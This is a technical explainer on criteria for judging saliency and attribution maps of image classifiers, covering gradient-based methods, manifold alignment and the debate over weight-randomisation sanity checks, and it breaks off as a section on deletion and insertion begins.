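# Criteria for Meaningful Saliency and Attribution Explanations of Image Classifiers

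## Attribution maps, what they claim, and the data manifold

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives every pixel of an image a score that should reflect how much that pixel mattered to an image classifier's decision. People usually view the scores as a heatmap. For a photograph labelled "dog", the heatmap might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the grass.

People want attribution maps because image classifiers are opaque. A modern classifier is a neural network, which applies successive weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights learned from labelled examples. Nobody can tell why it made a decision by inspecting millions of weights, and its reasons can be bad. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that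 highlighted the snow would have made the problem easy to see.

That only works if the map is right. For most images nobody knows what the right map would look like, so researchers have proposed indirect criteria for a good map. To understand what each criterion tests, readers need to know what the scores are and how people compute them.

### From pixels to a class score

A trained image classifier takes an image as a list of brightness values. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, three per pixel for red, green and blue. If we write the list as a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the image is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and any change to the image is an arrow in that space.

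For each class $c$ the network computes a raw score $S_c(x)$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

With logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the probability of "cat" is about 0.87. If only the "dog" logit changes, dropping to 1, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.96, although there is no further evidence of a cat. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images that score highly for a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability by suppressing the competing classes. Much of the later work on attribution also explains the logit of the predicted class. However, a map of one logit can highlight a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

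The basic ingredient of most methods is the input gradient, the list of derivatives of the logit with respect to each pixel value:

$$\nabla S_c(x) = \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

One backward pass through the network yields all $d$ numbers. They describe the best linear approximation to the network near $x$. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

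$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a map by taking absolute values and, for colour images, keeping the largest of each pixel's three values. The map has one unsigned number per pixel, so it does not distinguish pixels that count against the class from pixels that count for it.

### Sensitivity and contribution

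"How does the output change if this pixel changes?" and "how much did this pixel contribute to the output?" sound like two wordings of one question. A linear model is enough to separate them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model of an investor's capital after ten years, given two investments:

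$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment, however much the investor has already put into each. If the investor has put 50,000 into the first and 2,000 into the second, the final capital is 72,500, with 52,500 from the first and 20,000 from the second. The second investment therefore has the higher sensitivity and the first has the higher contribution, and both rankings are correct.

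In images, the gap between sensitivity and contribution is widest at dark pixels. If a linear classifier computes $S = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and black is encoded as 0, brightening a black pixel that has a large weight changes the score a lot, even though the pixel's current contribution, $w_i x_i$, is zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. A map that multiplies by pixel values will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it correctly.

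A contribution is also measured relative to a baseline. The 52,500 is what the first investment added compared with investing nothing there. For images, the baseline is another image, often an all-black one. With a black baseline, the black ball disappears from the map because its pixels are identical to the baseline's.

### The methods and their formulas

The simplest estimate of contribution for a deep network copies the linear case. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel value by its derivative:

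$$\text{Input}\times\text{Gradient}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, Input × Gradient is exactly $w_i x_i$. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, and its value at the image can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so Input × Gradient is also 0, although only $x$ could have raised the output. This is usually called saturation.

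Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects the slope along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the path runs through ever brighter versions of the image. In the one-input example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so IG equals $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the full change in the output. (Sundararajan and colleagues write the formula for an output between 0 and 1. It works in the same way for a logit.)

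The match is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the logit along the path. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all pixels of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the derivative for pixel $i$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$ on one side and the sum of the IG scores on the other:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

This property, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning. A score of +2 represents two units of logit, whereas a raw gradient is only a slope. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, and they advise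 users to check that the scores add up to the change in output.

Input × Gradient is the crudest version of the same sum, with a black baseline and a single step taken at the image itself. It satisfies completeness for linear models but not in general.

SmoothGrad goes after a different defect. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like scattered specks, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives jump about at scales too small to matter. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a tiny step between two images that a person cannot tell apart, and the values swung sharply. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

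$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the maps that looked best to them, and beyond 50 copies they saw little further change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the average in this form approximates the exact gradient of another function, namely the classifier blurred by the same noise. SmoothGrad is thus still a measure of sensitivity, for a smoother model than the one in use. (With absolute values inside the average, as some versions have it, the identity breaks.)

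Three further methods matter for the tests that researchers have run.

Guided Backpropagation, defined by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it sets to zero each entry for which either the forward input or the incoming backward signal is negative. The resulting maps are sharp, but its inventors note that they are no longer true gradients.

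*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the spatial average of the logit's gradient with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the paper's networks, which shows regions when enlarged to the size of the image.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common variant, ε-LRP, reduces to Input × Gradient in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU.

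### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier's output is one number while an attribution map has $d$, so infinitely many maps fit a single prediction. Completeness does not narrow the choice much. Giving every pixel an equal share of the change in output satisfies it, but the resulting map is useless. Bach and colleagues make the same point about their own conservation rule with a counterexample in which the scores add up correctly but all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs that pushed the prediction the other way.

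Further axioms rule out more candidates. Implementation invariance, for example, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that, among methods that integrate along a single path, IG is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. But the axioms don't determine the baseline, and changing it can change the scores greatly. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives each input $\tfrac{1}{2}$. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct, because an input's contribution is defined only relative to a baseline.

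Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical evaluations they could think of would distinguish errors in the map from errors in the model or side effects of altering the image. For example, they describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which IG also highlights the leaf under the insect. The map may be wrong, or the network may have learned that these butterflies sit on leaves, in which case a map confined to the butterfly would be wrong. A box that a person has drawn around the butterfly cannot settle this, because it records where the object is rather than what the network used.

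The same example shows why a convincing map is weak evidence. Viewers find a map convincing when it matches their own idea of what matters in the image, so if the classifier relies on the snow, the correct map ought to look wrong to them. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so they inspected 200 random images by eye and judged whether the highlights sat on the object. By that standard, SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient and IG. They also conceded that the specks SmoothGrad removes might be accurate, because the network might depend on scattered pixels.

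Much of the visual appeal of attribution maps comes from steps that have little to do with the network. Multiplying the gradient by the image can add the image's edges to the map, even where the gradient has none. A few extreme values can make a heatmap almost entirely black unless someone caps the scale, for example at the 99th percentile, and someone must also choose whether to show signed or absolute values. Plausible maps of the same decision also often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the sharpest-looking maps depend very little on the network's weights, but this finding applies to specific methods and needs a separate test.

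### The data manifold and its tangent space

Understanding the criteria also requires the concept of a data manifold. Nearly all points in a 1,024-dimensional pixel space look like television static. Handwritten digits or photographs of dogs fill only a tiny part of the space, and researchers commonly assume that this part is a thin curved surface, which they call the data manifold.

The plane, where $d = 2$, gives the simplest example. Suppose the only realistic points are those on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The circle is a one-dimensional manifold because one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. At $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, a small step that stays near the circle has to follow the tangent direction $t = (-0.8, 0.6)$, while the direction $n = (0.6, 0.8)$ leads straight outwards. A step of length 0.1 along $t$ ends about 0.005 away from the circle, and a step of the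 same length along $n$ ends 0.1 away, about twenty times as far.

Now let the attribution at this point be the vector $e = (-1, 2)$. Its projection onto the tangent line is the part of it that runs along the line:

$$\mathrm{proj}\,e = (e \cdot t)\,t = 2t = (-1.6,\ 1.2)$$

Subtracting the projection leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is $n$ and is perpendicular to the tangent. The projection has length 2 and the whole vector has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the fraction of this attribution in the tangent space is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. A fraction of 1 would mean that the attribution is tangent to the circle, and 0 that it is perpendicular to it.

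The general definitions, as Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, set them out, have the same shape. A $k$-dimensional manifold in a $d$-dimensional space is a set that looks like ordinary $k$-dimensional space from close up. The tangent space at $x$ consists of the directions in which one can take a small step from $x$ and still be close to the manifold. It has $k$ dimensions, and with perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that span it, the projection is

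$$\mathrm{proj}\,e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (e \cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

For a handwritten 3, the tangent directions might include a slightly steeper slant or a slightly thicker stroke. Brightening forty unconnected pixels is not a tangent direction, because handwriting doesn't vary that way. The term "off-manifold" describes both images that lie outside the manifold and directions at right angles to the tangent space.

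Random noise is almost entirely off-manifold. A random vector's squared length is, on average, spread evenly over the $d$ perpendicular directions of the space, so the $k$ tangent directions get $k/d$ of it. The fraction of the vector's length in tangent space is therefore roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$. In one of the digit datasets that Bordt and colleagues built, $k$ is 10 and $d$ is 1,024, so this fraction is about 0.1.

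Unlike a circle, the manifold of natural images has no known equation, so any tangent space for real photographs is an estimate. It is also not clear that every attribution is a direction. The input gradient is one, since it points towards the small change that raises the logit fastest. IG and Input × Gradient produce lists of contributions, and it is less obvious what moving an image along such a list would mean. Bordt and colleagues project all of them onto the tangent space in the same way.

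### What "meaningful" can stand for

Researchers who call an attribution map meaningful may mean any of at least five properties, and a map can have some of these without the others.

The least demanding criterion is that the map depends on the model. An edge detector outlines the objects in an image, but it would produce the same outlines for every classifier, including one with random weights, so its output doesn't explain the classifier. Minimal tests of this kind, which any explanation should pass, are called sanity checks.

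A stronger demand, usually called faithfulness, is that the map predicts what the model does. Changing a high-scoring pixel should change the output. For very small changes, the input gradient meets this demand almost by definition, however noisy it looks. It may not predict the effect of blanking out a patch of the image, because that is a large change and the slope may not stay constant over it.

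Another test is whether the map finds the features that matter to the classifier. This requires a case where those features are known independently of the map, for instance because an experimenter planted a telltale mark in the training images and confirmed that the classifier relies on it. A map could highlight the mark and still get the sizes of the scores wrong, so passing this test does not guarantee that the map accurately predicts the output.

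Another criterion is usefulness to a person with a task, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. A list of 150,528 attribution values may be perfectly faithful and still not help that person. Sarpong and Commey observe that evaluations with domain experts on real tasks remain rare, although they are often the most directly relevant to decisions about use.

Finally, a map can be meaningful in that it relates to realistic changes of the image. Bordt and colleagues have this sense in mind. They propose alignment with the tangent space as a necessary condition for a meaningful explanation, by which they mean one that is "structured and explanatory", roughly one where a person can see a pattern in the map and connect it with the decision. They do not claim that alignment is sufficient. A random direction in the tangent space of a handwritten 3 has a perfect alignment score of 1,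 even though it can be chosen without using the classifier.

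## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared attribution maps for a trained classifier with the output of an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. Looking at the maps could not show whether they depended on the classifier, so the researchers proposed destroying what the model has learned, computing the map again and measuring how much it changes. A map that stays the same is useless for debugging, because a broken model would have produced the same map.

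### Randomising the weights

The first of the two tests replaces trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps of the same image before and after. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layer that outputs the logits, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, until the whole network is random. In the independent version, the experimenter randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

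Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade in 17 steps on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, which they trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, first by signed score and then by absolute value. For the ImageNet maps, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. They compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find out what a value near zero means. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

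The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly when the weights changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not, on any architecture or dataset tested. Neither did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For an Inception v4 network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights.

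Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient gave mixed results. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, the bird was still visible in the map for a photograph of a junco, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation stayed well above zero. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A four-pixel image is enough to show how this happens. Let the image be $x = (0, 0, 1, 1)$, two black background pixels and two pixels of a bright pen stroke. Suppose the trained network has the gradient $(0.5, -0.3, 0.8, 0.6)$ and the random one has $(-0.4, 0.7, -0.5, 0.9)$. Multiplying by the image gives the maps

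$$(0,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,\ 0,\ -0.5,\ 0.9).$$

In absolute value, both maps are dark on the background and bright on the stroke, and their rank correlation is 0.78 even though the gradients are unrelated. With the signs kept, the correlation is −0.33. Over many random gradients, the signed correlation averages zero, because flipping every sign in the random gradient flips the sign of the correlation. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied real images by random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images that are mostly black.

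Multiplication by the image is not the only way for edges to get into a map. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the derivative of its output $s$ with respect to a pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} w_{q-p}\, a_q,$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3 × 3 block of positions centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight that connects $p$ to position $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ lets the signal through and 0 otherwise. In a uniform region, the positions around a pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same derivative. Near an edge some are on and others off, and the derivative takes different values. The edges therefore show up in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

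### Shuffling the labels

A network with random weights is an odd comparison because nobody would deploy one, so the second test uses a network trained on random labels. The experimenter randomly assigns the training labels to the images and trains the network until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues trained to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared this network's maps of test images with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on random diagnoses of CT scans produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

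On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With IG and Input × Gradient, the signs changed but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake those maps for legitimate ones.

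### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had already proposed the opposite sanity check in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They change the numbers that encode the image, adjust the network so that its output is exactly the same, and require the map to stay the same too.

A first-layer unit with weight 2 and bias 0.5 turns a pixel value of 0.3 into $2 \times 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1$. If we subtract 1 from every pixel and raise the bias to 2.5, the pixel becomes −0.7 and the unit still produces $2 \times (-0.7) + 2.5 = 1.1$. In general, if the input shifts by $m$, changing the bias from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$ keeps the unit's output the same. All later layers then receive the same values, so the predictions and input gradients are identical, but weight times pixel value changes from 0.6 to −1.4.

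Kindermans and colleagues did this with a fully connected MNIST network of 98.3% accuracy, shifting the pixel range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 0]$. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, while Input × Gradient and a form of LRP gave different ones. The IG map changed when the baseline image was all zeros but stayed the same when the baseline used the darkest value in the dataset. SmoothGrad's maps changed only when those of its underlying method did.

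Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the digits by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, again with biases that cancelled the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps for every baseline they tried. One can also choose the shift so that the Input × Gradient map shows a picture picked in advance, as they did with a hand-drawn cat. Shifting a pixel with value $x$ and slope $g$ by $s/g - x$ gives it the score $s$.

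It is debatable how much this result counts against IG. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so with an all-zero baseline the two maps measure contributions relative to different images and should differ. If the user shifts the baseline together with the image, both $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so IG does not change, even when the shift is a checkerboard. A fixed rule such as "always use zeros" is what fails the test. Passing doesn't prove much either. Guided Backpropagation passes the constant shift, and an edge detector would too, since adding the same number everywhere doesn't change differences in brightness.

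### Signs, multipliers and the choice of task

Most of the dispute over the 2018 results has been about IG and Guided Backpropagation. Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that IG passes the cascading test when one compares signed scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The data of Adebayo and colleagues already showed this. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which matters for IG because scores of +2 and −2 indicate opposite effects of a pixel. But many people look at heatmaps of absolute values, and IG does fail the test when used that way.

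Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the effect of the factor $(x - x')$ by computing IG on an Inception network with and without it. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade, and SSIM was almost half its value with the factor. Spearman correlation was near zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about the usual form of IG. They advise users to look at maps with and without the factor.

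*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies Input × Gradient and LRP so that they pass the tests. The method uses the gradients of all the logits, has the labels compete for each pixel, and sets the scores of irrelevant pixels to zero. The paper suggests that this may also improve the maps. It recommends developing checks that change the network less, since both original checks change it drastically.

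Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend Guided Backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, and the correct map for the trained network presumably highlights it too. The two maps would then agree even if the method were sound. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

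They put this in causal terms. The task determines the trained model and also the images on which the experimenter tests it, so it confounds the comparison. To remove the confounding, one should average the difference between the maps over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $E$ is the map, $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random model. The original test is the case where $t$ ranges over natural tasks only.

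Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to use a particular part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task and both pictures for a random network. Like the plain gradient, it passed the test on these tasks.

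Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation is merely an edge detector. It doesn't help the analyst with the X-rays much, because the trained and random networks gave the same map on that task, and an analyst with only one map could not have known which network it came from. They conclude more generally that a condition both methods can meet may be too weak to distinguish between them.

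### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. They started from a discrepancy between two tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Input × Gradient and IG in an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches and measures how far the prediction drops. In the randomisation test, however, Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods, and LRP also did poorly.

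One reason lies in the similarity measure. For a patch in the first map, $A$, and the same patch in the second, $B$, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where $m$ stands for the mean of a patch, $v$ for its variance and $\mathrm{cov}(A, B)$ for the covariance of the two patches. $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. A low SSIM counts as a good result, because it means that the map changed. With the means and variances fixed, and as long as the covariance is not negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The first fraction never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the result is then at most

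$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

For example, if both patches have mean 0 and variance 1, and $c_2$ is 0.01, then a covariance of 0.5 gives an SSIM of about 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives about 0.005.

Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so a method that generates new noise on each run would get a nearly perfect score. A random direction in the tangent space that is drawn once per image and then kept would fail, because it would be the same for every model. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared error between normalised maps, so switching to one of those measures doesn't solve the problem.

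Balduzzi and colleagues found in 2017 that gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. The gradient does depend on the weights, but a noisy method will get a lower SSIM than a smooth one even if both depend on the weights to the same degree. We therefore cannot use the size of the change in a map to judge which method explains the model better.

### What randomising leaves in place

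The other reason is that, partway through the cascade, the network still has trained lower layers $\phi$ below a random upper part $g$, and computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g$ cannot respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map has to give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomisation, which makes the two maps similar.

Binder and colleagues showed this on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, by randomising everything above layer 12 with five random seeds. In the LRP maps, a lake's surface, skin and grass stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible. When they explained the activations at layer 12 without the upper layers, lake and grass already had low scores.

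Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives one group of large activations and another group of small ones, each large activation being at least $K$ times any small one, and all the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

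$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of small activations}}{\text{number of large activations}}}.$$

That is about 3% with groups of equal size and $K = 10$, and about 9% with nine times as many small activations. So when the trained lower layers respond strongly to the bird, the bird will probably also dominate the output of the random upper layers, even though that output no longer means "bird". The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on their experiments to extend it to whole networks.

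Some architectures preserve even more. A residual network (ResNet) has skip connections, which copy the values in one layer past the next few layers and add them back in. If one randomises a layer that a skip connection bypasses, the network is approximately

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x),$$

with the random weights $\theta$ affecting only the first term. In a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised single layers and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were still significantly correlated. For one of the late layers, they used LRP to separate the two terms. The part of the map that came through the skip connection hardly changed, and the part that came through the randomised weights changed a lot but was small. The whole map therefore stayed almost the same, and since the output had not changed much either, that is what a faithful map should do.

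These arguments justify some similarity between maps only while some of the trained weights remain, and none remain at the end of the cascade. Guided Backpropagation produced the same map of the X-ray even with every weight in the network random, which an inherited pattern of irrelevance cannot explain. Its good occlusion result does not show that its maps depend on what the network learned. In photographs with one prominent object, blurring that object will impair almost any classifier, so a map that only marks prominent objects may do well. The comparison by Binder and colleagues did not include an edge detector, which could have shown how much this effect contributed to the result.

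Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should only show whether randomisation has an effect, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They think it could be improved by excluding the pixels that the unrandomised layers don't respond to, and by excluding whatever passes through skip connections. Both exclusions are hard to define in general, and the second has to be worked out for each architecture.

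### Revised tests and vision transformers

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two revised versions of the test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents them at greater length. The smooth version uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. This avoids both the choice of which layers to randomise first and the biased similarity measures. Hedström et al. report more reliable results from both versions.

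The efficient version should also deal with the noise problem, since the complexity of the map doesn't rise for a method that produces noise both before and after the network is randomized, or for an edge detector. But it adds the assumption that a good method gives a simpler map for a trained network than for a random one.

Similarity measures are still in use, however, and a 2026 paper gives a good example of how much depends on them. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, trained small vision transformers on seven medical image datasets. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses learned attention weights to pass information between them. Angelakis's has 196 patches and a built-in map, in which the patch scores average exactly to the logit before a softmax turns them into positive numbers. For each method, Angelakis compared 28 maps before and after randomising all the weights:

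| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM (adapted) | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
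| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

(The two Rollout methods trace attention weights through the layers, the second with gradients as well. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the prediction. The divergence is 0 for identical maps and grows as they differ.)

RISE fails completely when maps are compared by cosine similarity, but passes when they are compared by the overlap of their most important patches, which is 0.096, the value two unrelated rankings would give. The cosine is misleading here because the scores are all positive and nearly equal. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by 20% around the same mean have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.96$, close to the value for the built-in map. Angelakis warns against relying on the cosine alone, but also writes that IG is the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures. The table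 supports that only for the cosine and the divergence. IG's maps changed less in their top patches than those of every other method except Attention Rollout.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies the cascade to larger networks, including ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and separates the map from the calculation behind it. The paper describes LRP and the gradient as games in which two players move backward through the network from the output towards the pixels. The players' choices define a probability for every path, and the map records only how much weight arrives at each pixel. To compare two networks, the paper uses the Hellinger distance between their path distributions $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$,

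$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}},$$

where the sum runs over all paths $\zeta$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no path in common.

The change in the paths jumped as soon as the first layer was randomised, then stayed near the level for a completely random network. The maps changed much less. Under full randomisation on ViT-B/16, the LRP map kept a rank correlation of magnitude 0.454, the highest of all the methods tested, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. On VGG-16, another LRP variant kept 0.341 and 0.457. So the backward calculation depends heavily on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the paths are added up at each pixel. The paper rightly does not excuse the maps on this basis, because users see only the maps.

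### What a fail and a pass establish

A fail is informative if the whole network was randomised and the maps were compared in the form people will see. What they see then comes mostly from the image and the architecture, so they should not use the map to judge whether the model has learned a shortcut, or anything at all. The finding holds only for that method on that kind of task, as the espresso and baboon examples show. For IG, it may apply to the heatmap of absolute values while the signed scores pass. High similarity after randomising a few upper layers, or one layer of a ResNet, is much weaker evidence against a map, because a faithful map could also stay similar.

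Passing these tests establishes very little. A program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights, excluding the biases, and display the resulting noise as a heatmap. Different weights produce a completely different heatmap, so it passes both randomisation tests. It also passes the input-shift test, because only the network's biases change and the heatmap stays the same. The heatmap depends entirely on the trained model, but its scores have no connection with how any pixel affects the prediction. It would fail the efficient test of Hedström et al., because the noise is no more complex after randomisation than before. A more direct test is to change the pixels it marks as important and see whether the prediction changes.

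## Testing whether highlighted pixels change the prediction

If a saliency map marks a dog's face as the reason for the label "dog", hiding the face should lower the classifier's score for "dog", and hiding the same amount of grass should lower it less. Most measures of faithfulness are based on this idea. They differ in which pixels the experimenter hides, what replaces those pixels and what counts as a good result, and which attribution method scores best often depends on these choices.

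### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two best-known measures and an attribution method, also called RISE. They wanted a test that does not depend on where people think the evidence is, unlike comparison with hand-drawn boxes.

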